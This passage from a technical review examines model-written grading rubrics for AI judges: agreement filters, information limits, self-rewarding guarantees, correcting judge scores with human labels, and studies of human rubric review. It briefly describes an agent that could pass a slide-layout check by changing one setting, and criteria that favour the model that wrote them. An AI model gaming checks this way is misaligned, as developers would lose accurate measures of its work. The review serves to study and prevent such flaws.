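Here $n_{\text{total}}$ is the number of answers judged and $n_{\text{agree}}$ is the number on which all the judges agree. At the strictest setting, the filter keeps a criterion if $\hat q$ is at least 0.80. A criterion with agreement on 17 of 20 answers scores 18/22, or 0.82, and is kept, while one with agreement on 15 scores 0.73 and is dropped. At this setting, the added 1 and 2 prevent the filter from keeping a criterion after only one or two answers. C2's judge, which also learns to reject rubrics, needs preference labels for training. This filter needs no labels, but it does need at least three judges.

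On legal tasks, the filter raised kappa between the judges' majority verdicts and human verdicts from 0.604 to 0.743. On two sets of financial tasks, kappa rose from 0.85 to 0.97 and from 0.88 to 0.97, but a language model produced the reference verdicts for those tasks.

Discarding a disputed criterion has an advantage over rewriting it, because rewriting requires choosing between two readings of a clause, and a wrong choice produces a clear criterion that rewards the wrong thing. Pombal and colleagues also found that removing criteria with low agreement reduced self-preference on IFEval.

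But Han and Kim scored the same items before and after rewriting, while *CalibratedRubric* reports results only for the criteria its filter kept. The filter selects from verdicts the judges have already given, so it can raise agreement without changing any of them. If judges match people on 90% of verdicts for clear criteria and 60% for unclear ones, with equal numbers of each, overall agreement is 75%. Removing every unclear criterion raises it to 90%.

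Filtering out criteria that judges apply inconsistently can be useful, since a score based on reliable verdicts is easier to trust. But the filter may also remove criteria that matter a great deal, such as speaking kindly to a frightened patient, because judges disagree about them. It also keeps any criterion that all the judges misapply in the same way. On the legal tasks, a criterion's estimated consistency correlated at only 0.127 with how often the judges agreed with people on it, and the judges still said "yes" on 56 to 63% of verdicts, compared with 47% for people.

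Chen, Sun and colleagues don't report how many criteria the filter kept for the legal tasks. For the financial tasks, it kept 286 of 624 criteria in one set and 81 of 195 in the other, so it removed more than half of each. A developer would need someone who knows the subject to check whether any of the removed criteria were important.

Even close agreement with people's verdicts doesn't guarantee a useful score. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers evaluated model-written answers to legal tasks, with the answers intended to fall at three levels of quality. The lawyers' rubric scores had an average rank correlation of 0.150 with the intended order, compared with 0.908 for their direct comparisons between answers. A judge that reproduced all the lawyers' rubric verdicts would therefore have ranked the answers just as poorly.

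## What can be proved about self-written criteria, and how much a small human sample adds

Experiments show how particular criteria performed with particular models. A few mathematical results apply more widely, including a limit on what models can learn about people's wishes without new evidence from people.

### The information limit

Let $H$ be what people want from answers to a certain prompt, $M$ a model that human intent has partly shaped through training, and $C$ the criteria the model writes. With the prompt held fixed, the model has only its own contents and random sampling to work with, so $H$ can affect $C$ only through $M$. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, then gives

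$$I(H;C)\le I(H;M)$$

Here $I(A;B)$ is the mutual information between two things, which measures in bits how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The proof takes one line, because there are two ways to split up the information that the model and the criteria together hold about $H$:

$$I(H;M)+I(H;C\mid M)=I(H;C)+I(H;M\mid C)$$

The second term on the left is what the criteria would add for someone who already knew everything in the model. That term is zero, and the last term on the right can't be negative, so $I(H;C)$ can't exceed $I(H;M)$.

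Suppose people are equally likely to want brief or detailed answers, and the model guesses correctly which they want 90% of the time. Its guess then carries 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to know what they want. If its rubric expresses that guess correctly 90% of the time, the rubric matches what people want 82% of the time and carries only 0.32 bits. Rewriting the rubric or sampling a hundred more can bring the total information closer to 0.53 bits but never above it.

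The prompt has to stay fixed because it can reveal something about $H$, for example by setting a word limit. A reference answer, a written content policy or another company's model can also add information that $M$ lacks.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the same inequality to repeated training. If each version of a model learns only from the previous version's output, its information about the task can't increase from one round to the next. With an outside signal $S$, the limit becomes

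$$I(H;M_{t+1})\le I(H;M_t)+I(H;S\mid M_t)$$

The last term is the information the signal carries about $H$ that the current model doesn't already contain. Li and colleagues count frozen judges and fixed rubrics as outside signals because these don't change with the model. But a stable signal isn't necessarily informative. A frozen copy of the starting model can restore information that later versions have lost, but it can't add any that the starting model lacked.

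Li and colleagues also describe a judge from their own ongoing work that inferred unstated rubrics from conversations and trained on its own earlier verdicts. Although the answers stayed the same, the judge accepted fewer of them each round until it rejected nearly all of them. Li and colleagues say the inequality predicts this, but they give no figures. The inequality only rules out a gain in information, so it is also consistent with a judge that drifts towards accepting everything or doesn't drift at all.

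### Why self-written criteria can still help

A model trained on a vast amount of human writing may contain far more information about what people want than a ten-item rubric can express. If so, the limit is very high, and the practical difficulty is putting that information into a form that a judge or policy can use.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an intercepted message in code. In the standard theory, the coded message holds as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode it. For any real reader, the plain text is far more useful. They therefore define usable information as

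$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

where $\mathcal V$ is the set of prediction methods available to the reader. $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the lowest average error these methods can achieve in predicting $Y$ without seeing $X$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$ is the lowest they can achieve after seeing it. Computation can increase this quantity, although it can't increase mutual information.

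When a model writes a rubric, the judge is the reader. The *EvoLM* rubric that required the number 144 was useful to its small judge, even though a stronger model could have worked out everything in it from the question.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) offer a similar explanation in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They suggest that models are often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one, so a model can use its own assessments to bring out "hidden knowledge". In tests of seven models on six tasks, they sampled 50 answers and kept the one the model rated most probable. This often beat the usual shortcut of choosing the most likely next word at each step. But the method works only if the model rates better answers more highly, and otherwise it favours the model's mistakes.

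Gains of this kind can also run out. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a self-training system called R-Zero on mathematics for 15 rounds. One part of the system wrote questions, another answered them, and the most common answer counted as correct. Accuracy on separate problems peaked in round 4 and later declined. The researchers also trained a small model on each round's text and measured how much harder the next round's text was for it to predict. This measure of novelty had reached zero by round 3, before accuracy peaked, while four more familiar warning signs, including the variety of the output, showed no clear pattern. The measure may help a developer decide when to stop, but it doesn't measure the quality of the new material, because nonsense would also be hard to predict.

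Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, point out that if one model family supplies the proposals, the target and the judgement, a rising score may only reflect greater agreement within the system. They don't think people have to stay in the loop, as long as something such as an experiment or a proof checker can still prove the model wrong. For a question about what people want, that check usually has to be evidence from people.

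### Two standards that fit the same evidence

Suppose two hospitals use the same model to write a rubric for discharge letters. Doctors at the first want a letter to list every medicine the patient takes, while doctors at the second want only the medicines that changed during the stay. Both hospitals give the model the same thousand pairs of letters, with the better letter in each pair marked. None of the patients took any medicines before admission, so every medicine is new and the two standards favour the same letter in every pair.

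The model has the same evidence in both cases, so it could write a different rubric for each hospital only by chance. If it chooses "list every medicine", it will be right at the first hospital and wrong at the second, where a patient may arrive with eleven long-standing prescriptions and leave with one more. A second model could check the rubric against all thousand pairs and find no error. Choosing between the standards takes 1 bit of information, and the models have none of that information. A doctor could supply it by answering one question about the patient with eleven prescriptions.

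Something similar happens when developers correct a judge for favouring long answers. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), the correction helps on LLMBar, where the human labels don't reward presentation. On SummEval, a set of news summaries, people gave longer summaries higher scores (a correlation of 0.79). With the length correction, the method found 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%, over 20 articles. The judge's preference for length was a bias on LLMBar but partly justified on SummEval, and nobody could have told which from the judge's scores alone.

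### What the self-rewarding guarantee covers

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove a guarantee for a model that rewards itself over repeated rounds. Their model doesn't write a rubric or use a judge. The reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ in round $t$ is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives to that answer:

$$r_t(y\mid x)=\log \pi_t(y\mid x)$$

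Training raises this reward but penalizes the model for moving too far from its previous version. Suppose a model, when asked for the capital of Australia, answers "Sydney" 60% of the time and "Canberra" 40% of the time. With a penalty weight of 1 and no sampling error, each round squares the two probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The probability of "Sydney" rises from 60% to 69%, then 84%, then 96%.

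The main theorem limits how often the model remains unsure of its own favourite answer. After $T$ rounds with $n$ pairs of sampled answers in each, consider the share of prompts on which the top answer has a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, this share is at most

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\sqrt{\frac{1}{nc}}\;+\;\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\;\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

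Here $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives to its top answer on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap, in log-probability, between the top answer and the runner-up. For the starting model, $\kappa_0$ is the average over prompts of 1 divided by the top answer's probability, so it equals 4 if that probability is always 0.25. The proof assumes that $c$ and $\gamma$ are above zero, that the penalty is weak enough, and that the type of model used can represent the ideal result of training.

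Fu and colleagues emphasise that the second term, which contains the effect of a poor starting model, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. But by their definitions $\kappa_0$ can't be larger than $1/c$, since $c$ is the lowest probability in any round, including the start. The second term is therefore never larger than the first, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound. Quadrupling the samples per round also halves it.

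The formula doesn't include human intent. The model that says "Sydney" 96% of the time counts as a success because it is now confident in its top answer. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". They describe the later rounds as efficient learning, but the bound still measures only the model's confidence in its own answer.

The guarantee therefore concerns the model's consistency with itself. Greater consistency improves answers when the model's most probable answer is usually right. Huang and colleagues found some support for this condition on mathematics problems, where one model gave noticeably higher probabilities to its correct solutions. Experiments are needed to show whether the most probable answer is also usually what people want from a medical answer or a legal memo.

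### Correcting many model scores with a few human ones

If people have to supply the missing information, the practical question is how much. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine many cheap model scores with a few trusted human scores to estimate an average, such as the share of a policy's answers that doctors would accept.

Suppose a judge applies a model-written rubric to 10,000 answers and passes 82% of them. Doctors read another 200 answers chosen at random, and the judge scores those too:

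| | Doctors accept | Doctors reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 134 | 26 | 160 |
| Judge fails | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The judge passed 80% of these answers and the doctors accepted 70%, so the judge was too generous by 10 points. Subtracting those 10 points from the 82% gives a corrected estimate of 72%. In symbols,

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i)-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(X_j)-Y_j\big)$$

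where $f$ is the judge's verdict, $Y$ is the doctors' verdict, and $N$ and $n$ are the numbers of answers in the large and small samples. The 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the judge's errors and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of its verdicts. The first term makes up nearly all of the total because $n$ is small, so scoring another 100,000 answers with the judge would barely reduce it.

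| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 answers | 82% | ±0.8 points |
| Doctors alone, 200 answers | 70% | ±6.4 points |
| Both, with the correction | 72% | ±5.4 points |
| Both, with a tuned weight | 71% | ±5.1 points |

The judge's own result has the narrowest margin, but that margin covers only sampling error, not the judge's bias. The last row uses a refinement from *PPI++* (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023), which gives the judge's scores less weight when they correlate weakly with the human scores. With that weighting, 200 human labels combined with the judge's scores are about as informative here as 310 human labels alone.

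*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning such a study: the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. In this example the correlation is 0.6, so a developer needs about 36% fewer labels for the same precision.

The correction requires the two samples to come from the same source. The model's scores also must not depend on the human labels used to correct them, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses. A developer who rewrites the rubric until it fits those 200 verdicts therefore needs new labels to measure its remaining error. Further training also requires new labels, because the policy may have learned to write answers that the judge overrates more than before.

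The effect of the correction also depends on what the doctors judge. If they only check whether an answer meets each criterion, the correction removes the judge's mistakes in applying the rubric but leaves the rubric's own faults. If they decide whether they would accept the whole answer, the correction also accounts for how wrong or missing criteria affect the average, but the developer still can't tell from it which criterion is missing.

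Another approach is to estimate how often the judge passes good answers and how often it fails bad ones, then correct the score for both rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that an uncorrected judge overrates weak models and underrates strong ones. For example, a judge that passes 90% of good answers and fails 70% of bad ones would score a model at 60% if its true score is 50%, and at 84% if its true score is 90%, which shrinks a gap of 40 points to 24.

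*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) also estimates these rates, but restricts them to a range that the human labels make plausible. This allows some bias in exchange for less random error. The best version of the method had a mean squared error up to about 30% lower than the strongest alternative, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce.

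### How many labels a judge can replace

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on this kind of saving. Each answer is either right or wrong, and a judge guesses which. Let $b$ be the share of answers the tested model gets right, $a$ the share of the judge's verdicts that are correct, and $\rho$ the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. For any method that is correct on average,

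$$\text{if } 0.5\le a\le b,\ \text{ then }\ \rho^2\le 0.5\ \text{ and }\ \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}\le 2$$

The last fraction is the largest factor by which the judge can multiply the value of each human label. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it tests, it can at best halve the number of human labels needed, for example from 1,000 to 500, however many answers it scores.

The saving is often smaller. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a judge fails five of the right answers and passes five of the wrong ones. The judge is correct 90% of the time, but its verdicts have a correlation of only 0.44 with the correct ones, so it replaces about a fifth of the human labels. High agreement can be misleading here because a judge that passed every answer would also be correct 90% of the time. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90% agreement can overstate or understate a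 model's score by up to 10 points. A developer who knew only the agreement rate could therefore be sure of ranking two models correctly only if their true scores differed by more than 20 points.

They also calculated how far a judge's verdicts could reduce the need for human labels on real benchmarks. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, yes/no verdicts more than doubled the value of human labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On the chat benchmark MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts never doubled that value.

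The limit is less strict when judging is easier than answering. In a related result, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the tested model can multiply the value of each label by up to four. Checking an answer against a precise criterion may well be easier than writing the answer, but the verdict has to match people's opinion of the whole answer, not only of the points in the rubric. A model that judges its own answers by its own criteria is probably close to the case in the theorem, unless it has outside help such as an answer key.

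The theorem doesn't cover estimates with some bias, such as those of Shen and colleagues, or sampling that concentrates human effort where the judge is least reliable. Dorner and colleagues tested one such sampling method and found that, for leading models, it rarely did better than a factor of two either.

### How many rubrics to check

A sample that measures an average well may still miss a rare fault. At the second hospital, the rubric might score 99 of every 100 letters correctly, so an estimate with a margin of 5 points wouldn't reveal the fault.

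Let $p$ be the share of rubrics that contain a fault, and $s$ the chance that a reviewer who reads a faulty rubric notices the fault. The chance that $n$ independent random checks catch at least one fault is

$$1-(1-ps)^n$$

Setting this to 95% gives the number of checks required, which is roughly 3 divided by $ps$:

| Share of rubrics with a fault | Reviewer notices every fault | Notices half | Notices 1 in 20 | Notices 1 in 100 |
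|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 1,197 | 5,990 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

The first column is encouraging because a few hundred checks are feasible, and the number doesn't depend on whether the developer has 10,000 rubrics or a million. But the checks can catch one fault and still miss most of the others. If 100 of 10,000 rubrics are faulty, 299 error-free checks will find about three of them. The sample is most useful if those three reveal a common cause, such as an instruction to the rubric generator, that the developer can fix for all the rubrics.

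The right-hand columns may be more realistic for omissions, which are hard to spot by reading the rubric alone. If $s$ is zero, people will never catch the fault, however many rubrics they read. Even a clean result can leave many faults undetected. After 299 checks without a fault, a developer can be 95% confident that $ps$ is below 1%. At that confidence, fewer than 1% of rubrics are faulty if reviewers notice every fault, but as many as 20% could be if they notice only one fault in 20.

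The developer therefore needs an estimate of $s$ as well as a count of checks. To estimate $s$, the developer can remove an important criterion from some good rubrics, mix them in with the rest, and count how many of the gaps reviewers notice. An average can still mislead if some faults are obvious and others invisible. If reviewers always notice a wrong dose and never notice a missing safety criterion, and the two faults are equally common, $s$ averages 0.5. Reviewers would probably find a wrong dose in the 598 checks in the table, but they would never find a missing safety criterion.

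Adding a second reviewer reduces the number of rubrics to check but increases the total number of readings. If two people each independently notice half of the faults, together they notice 75%, and the number of rubrics to check at a fault rate of 1% falls from 598 to 398. But both people have to read each rubric, for a total of 796 readings. If the goal is to find at least one fault, it is better for them to read different rubrics. Making faults easier to notice saves more, since doubling $s$, the share of faults a reviewer notices, halves the number of readings.

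### When faults cluster or the rubrics keep changing

The formula assumes that each check is an independent random draw from all the rubrics. Suppose 10,000 rubrics cover 100 topics equally, and all 100 rubrics on one topic share a fault. The fault rate is 1%, so 299 random checks from the whole collection have about a 95% chance of finding the fault. But if reviewers save time by choosing three topics at random and reading all 300 rubrics on them, the chance of including the faulty topic is 3%.

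Clustering can also help reviewers who know where to look. Suppose 1% of prompts raise safety questions, half of the rubrics for these are faulty, and the rest of the collection is sound. Only 0.5% of all rubrics are then faulty, so random sampling needs 598 checks even if reviewers notice every fault. Sampling only the safety rubrics needs five. The very poor safety rubrics in *RubricBench* suggest that safety is a good place to start, but a developer should also sample the other rubrics at random, since some clusters will be in places nobody suspects.

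Rewriting the rubrics makes earlier checks out of date. If a model rewrites them in each of ten rounds, and 1% are faulty every time, a reviewer who notices every fault needs 299 new checks per round, or 2,990 in total, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault in any given round. The chance of finding one in all ten rounds is then only about 60% (0.95^10). Raising that to 95% takes 525 checks per round, or 5,250 in total. A reviewer who notices half of the faults needs about twice as many checks.

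If the same fault persists from round to round, the developer could instead spread 300 checks over the ten rounds and still have a 95% chance of finding it by the end. But by then the policy may have trained on the faulty rubrics for most of the ten rounds. In *EvoLM* and in Sheng and colleagues' method, the model writes new rubrics throughout training, so people never have a finished set to approve. A developer could make review manageable by freezing the rubrics between checks and having people read mainly the criteria that changed. They would also read a random sample of the policy's new answers, in case the fault is something the rubrics don't cover.

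## How well people review criteria drafted by a model

How many rubrics people need to check depends on how often they notice a fault in one. Reviewers miss some faults because they read carelessly. They miss others because they haven't yet seen the kind of answer that the rubric gets wrong, and more careful reading doesn't help with those.

### Criteria that change during grading

The nine practitioners who led Shankar and colleagues to the idea of criteria drift were using a tool called EvalGen, in which a person and a model write the criteria together. It is meant for developers who run the same prompt on many inputs, and it works in four steps:

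1. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests yes/no criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to.
2. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion. Some are short programs, and others are instructions for a judge model.
3. Meanwhile, the tool shows the developer one answer at a time to mark as good or bad.
4. For each criterion, the tool keeps the check that best fits these marks, then reports how well the whole set fits them.

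The measure of fit combines coverage $c$, the share of bad answers that the checks fail, with the false failure rate $f$, the share of good answers that they fail:

$$\text{alignment}=\frac{2\,c\,(1-f)}{c+(1-f)}$$

If the checks fail 73% of the bad answers and 39% of the good ones, alignment is 66%. When the checks fail only a small share of the bad answers (low coverage), criteria may be missing, because a bad answer that passes every check has a fault that none of them caught. Low coverage could also mean that a check works badly.

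Shankar and colleagues first compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that chooses criteria without a person. On product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad answers and SPADE's nine caught 49%, with the same false failure rate. On notes extracted from doctors' calls with patients, EvalGen used three checks and SPADE used five, but both caught only a third of the bad answers. Having a person choose the criteria removed unnecessary checks in both cases but helped catch more bad answers in only one. The comparison somewhat favours EvalGen, because the researchers who chose its criteria also decided which answers were bad.

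The practitioners then used the tool for up to 40 minutes, mostly on a prompt that picks out well-known people and organisations from tweets. Eight of the nine were pleased that the suggested criteria matched what they wanted. They were much more divided on whether the finished checks agreed with their marks, giving ratings from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to participants still being unsure of their own criteria while grading.

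Two participants had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the answers varied, both wanted to require this only of most names. Others added criteria when they came across a new kind of mistake. One participant twice marked an answer as bad despite not thinking it was, to be consistent with earlier marks. Such marks may reflect a standard the reviewer has already given up.

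People can also read the same criterion differently without noticing. All the participants had a criterion against hashtags in the output. One wanted the tool to ignore "#Nike", while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same check, a program that looked for the hashtag character, but it suited only the second person. Neither reading would have been obvious from the criterion, but an answer containing "Nike" would reveal the difference, because the first person would reject it and the second would accept it.

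Approving a rubric before seeing any answers is therefore a weak check, even when the reviewer is experienced and attentive. Only two participants chose to grade some answers before asking for suggestions, and one of them found rules that the prompt didn't mention. A participant who had started with the suggestions told the researchers, "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first."

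Seeing answers isn't enough either if reviewers look only at the ones that fail. At the end, EvalGen showed a table of all 100 answers and the result of every check. Only one participant went through it answer by answer. The others mostly took one check at a time and looked at the answers that failed it, to see whether they deserved to. This works well for finding wrong criteria, but it can't reveal missing ones, because there are no failed answers to look at for a check that doesn't exist.

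Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants would have settled on final criteria with more time, since new answers would keep raising new questions. This is plausible, but one short session isn't enough evidence for it, and only three of the nine participants went back for another round.

### Writing criteria before and after seeing answers

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, separated the two stages more deliberately. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used a dietitian or tutor. For each of three prompts, participants spent about ten minutes writing criteria from the prompt alone, then read three models' answers and spent about fifteen minutes revising or adding to their criteria. Five models went through the same two stages.

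From the prompt alone, experts wrote criteria that drew on knowledge the prompt didn't contain. One dietitian required any recommended cereal to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. Lay people cared more about layout and plain language. The models mostly restated the task, as when one asked for "clear, actionable dietary advice" for a woman with Crohn's disease. (The researchers ran these models in August 2024 with minimal instructions, so current ones may well write more specific criteria.)

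Reading the answers helped people notice problems they hadn't foreseen. One dietitian added a rule against paleo diets and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. The models' new criteria, by contrast, tended to describe what the answers already contained. On a mathematics problem, a teacher wanted the hint to stop after the first step. A model added a criterion for a breakdown of the next steps, so a judge applying it would reward the behaviour the teacher wanted to prevent.

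The answers influenced the experts too. Before reading them, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand. Afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2. Criteria about asking the patient follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that concrete answers may have narrowed the experts' attention. But the later counts include only new or revised criteria, so a dietitian who had already covered follow-up questions had little reason to mention them again.

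Some of the new criteria look like copies of features in the answers. When one answer began by stating that the cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian added a criterion that an answer should state this right away. We can't tell from the criterion alone whether the dietitian had discovered a real preference or just found the format familiar.

Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria from the prompt first, then read the answers for errors and gaps. Lay users would contribute during ordinary usability tests, and models would check that the criteria cover the prompt's explicit requirements. The researchers haven't tried this workflow, and they didn't test whether any group's criteria lead to more reliable scores.

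Reviewers can follow the recommendation and still apply EvalGen's lesson that people need to see outputs, as long as they keep both lists. The first list records what an expert wanted before any model influenced them. The expert can then explain each difference between the lists, and a colleague can question any change made only because an answer happened to look a certain way.

### How much reviewers change a draft

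In the Google study *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted rubrics for judging patches, which are proposed fixes to faulty code. It drafted one rubric for each of 50 bugs after reading the bug report and the correct fix. One developer then edited the draft and gave reasons, and another confirmed the edits. All of these developers were among the paper's authors.

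They changed 44 of the 50 drafts. To measure the size of each change, Shi and colleagues counted the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the final version, then divided this by the draft's length. The median was 0.14 and the maximum 0.7, and no draft needed a complete rewrite. The reasons for the edits are more informative than their size. Some rubrics needed edits of several kinds:

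| Reason for the edit | Rubrics |
|---|---|
| Removing unnecessary requirements | 31 |
| Accepting fixes that differ from the reference fix | 10 |
| Correcting the model's errors | 9 |
| Clarifying what a fix should cover | 6 |
| Standardising wording and format | 5 |

The errors corrected in the nine rubrics included wrong diagnoses of what had caused the bug. Such an error can be serious and still take few keystrokes to fix. The typical draft had about 2,000 characters, so changing "must" to "must not" would count as an edit of only 0.002, although it reverses a requirement, while deleting a harmless 280-character paragraph would count as 0.14.

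Reviewers deleted text from 39 rubrics but added text to only three. Shi and colleagues conclude that the model's drafts tend to be too long rather than incomplete. This may be true here, because the model was given the correct fix and could turn each part into a requirement. But reviewers would also produce this pattern if they found it easier to object to an existing line than to think of a missing one. In *RubricBench*, where models wrote from the prompt alone, their rubrics lacked about half or more of the human criteria.

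### Good drafts or shallow review

A small edit can mean that the draft was good or that the reviewer missed most of its faults. If one draft has three faults and another has ten, and reviewers fix three in each, the edits will be about the same size, but the second draft will still have seven faults. Only someone who knows how many faults each draft had at the start can tell these cases apart.

Shi and colleagues did test whether the edits helped. A judge's agreement with human verdicts on 115 patches rose from a Cohen's kappa of 0.38 with the unedited drafts to 0.57 with the edited rubrics. Most of the improvement came from the judge accepting more of the valid patches, 93% with the edited rubrics compared with 66% with the drafts.

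However, the people who gave those verdicts also used the edited rubrics. If a reviewer had wrongly deleted a requirement, both the people and the judge would have ignored it, and their agreement could still have gone up. The result shows that the judge and the people applied the same rubrics in similar ways, but it is weaker evidence that the rubrics were right.

An earlier part of the study shows that a rubric can strongly affect human verdicts. Three developers judged 52 patches using rubrics they had each written, and their agreement was low (kappa 0.31). When two of them used the same rubric, kappa was between 0.53 and 0.84. When the same developer judged the patches twice with different rubrics, many verdicts changed (kappa 0.35 to 0.49), so the developers can't have been relying only on their own sense of what makes a good patch.

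Faults also remained after two people had approved each rubric. The three people who judged the 115 patches initially disagreed on 34 of them, in eight cases because the rubric was unclear, incomplete or conflicting. In a further test, the judge rejected five patches for supposed compilation errors, although all five had passed their tests. Shi and colleagues traced this to a requirement to update a certain file and add its dependencies, which was unnecessary for a patch that didn't use the file. Both reviewers had apparently approved the requirement, and the team found the problem only when it applied the rubric to patches. They suggest that reviewers try each rubric on a varied set of patches before approving it.

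For *PPT-Eval*, experts did something similar from the start, by simulating PowerPoint files in which an agent had completed the task to different degrees. They had to fix more than 81% of the drafts. One task was to give a slide a three-column layout, rearrange its content, and add a column explaining the difference between two forms of an eye condition. The draft checked that the layout setting had changed, but not that the content had moved or that the new column explained anything, so an agent could have passed that check by changing one setting.

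Reviewing criteria this carefully takes a lot of time. The experts spent 150 hours on 120 tasks, or 75 minutes per task. At that rate, reviewing the rubrics for the roughly 20,000 medical prompts that Gunjal and colleagues used for training would take 25,000 hours, more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. Medical rubrics may be quicker to check than PowerPoint rubrics, which contain program code, but even ten minutes each would add up to more than 3,300 hours. People can therefore seldom review all the rubrics in a training set closely, though they can closely review a sample or skim the whole set.

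### Letting a model decide what people read

One way to save time is triage, in which a model flags doubtful criteria and experts decide what to do with them. Microsoft's *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well AI systems understand Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, combines automatic checks with human decisions. For questions about the contents of a single file, a model wrote candidates and people selected and edited them. Automatic filters checked whether the file supported each item, two people reviewed the items, and a third settled disagreements.

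The benchmark has 5,414 criteria for its 120 expert-level questions, about 45 per question. A reviewer who had written neither the question nor the rubric checked each criterion. Shaik and colleagues found that experts reliably wrote correct answers but needed several attempts to break them into criteria that a model could judge. Common faults were duplicates, two claims in one criterion, ambiguous or overly broad wording, and criteria that only repeated the prompt.

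A model can triage faults of this kind well because they are visible in the text. For example, it can compare criteria and flag likely duplicates. But an omission leaves no text to flag, and a model may not identify a criterion that rewards its own habits as a fault.

Triage is riskiest when people read only the criteria the model flags. If a model flags 150 of 1,000 criteria, including 60 of the 100 faulty ones, experts who review those 150 perfectly will still miss the other 40. Reading a random 100 of the 850 unflagged criteria would turn up about five faulty ones, enough to show that the model is missing many. Without such a sample, the experts would know only how many of the model's flags were correct.

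People also aren't the better checkers for every kind of work. Shaik and colleagues had human readers answer most of the benchmark's single-file questions in one pass, with one reader per question. On Excel files, the readers scored 45.9%, while all three commercial systems scored higher, with the best at 72.6%. On Word files, the readers scored 78.6% and beat two of the three systems. The paper states that all three systems beat the readers on every file type, but its Word figures contradict this. The readers had general office skills rather than specialist knowledge. Still, the Excel result suggests using a program or a model to find values in large spreadsheets, and using experts' time to decide which values matter.

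### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring happens when the first thing a person sees pulls their later judgement towards it. A reviewer who starts from a draft with seven criteria may improve all seven and never consider an eighth. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. Both would make the edited rubric closer to the model's draft than a rubric written by the same person alone would be.

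The evidence for either effect in rubric review is mostly indirect. EvalGen's users usually kept the model's choice of whether to check a criterion with a program or a judge model, even in the rare cases where the choice made no sense, such as using a judge model to count words. This could be automation bias, or the users may have thought the setting didn't matter. Shankar and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people relied too much on AI systems.

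Szymanski and colleagues observed something like anchoring when experts' criteria came to resemble the answers they had read. But their participants never saw criteria written by a model, so a draft rubric might influence reviewers more or less than those answers did. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, developers' verdicts changed with the rubric, and people had written all the rubrics. This shows that reviewers tend to follow whatever standard they are given, and that the effect doesn't depend on trust in a machine.

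A controlled experiment would randomly assign reviewers to three groups. The first would review a model's draft with planted faults, including missing criteria. The second would write a rubric from a blank page. The third would write their own rubric and then review the same draft as the first group. If the first group restored fewer of the missing criteria than the second group wrote unprompted, the draft would be making omissions harder to notice. The third group's results would show whether writing a rubric first protects against this.

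Neither Shankar and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues planted faults in their drafts or tested self-serving criteria. *PPT-Eval* describes faults that its experts fixed, but this doesn't show how many they missed. These studies therefore provide no detection rate for the sample-size formulas.

A criterion that favours the model that wrote it can look reasonable to a reviewer who doesn't know that model's habits, so this bias would need a separate test. Researchers could take answers from several models, all rated equally good by people who hadn't seen the rubric, and check how many met the criterion. If 90% of the author model's answers met it and only 30% of the other models' answers did, the criterion would be favouring the author model for something people didn't reward.

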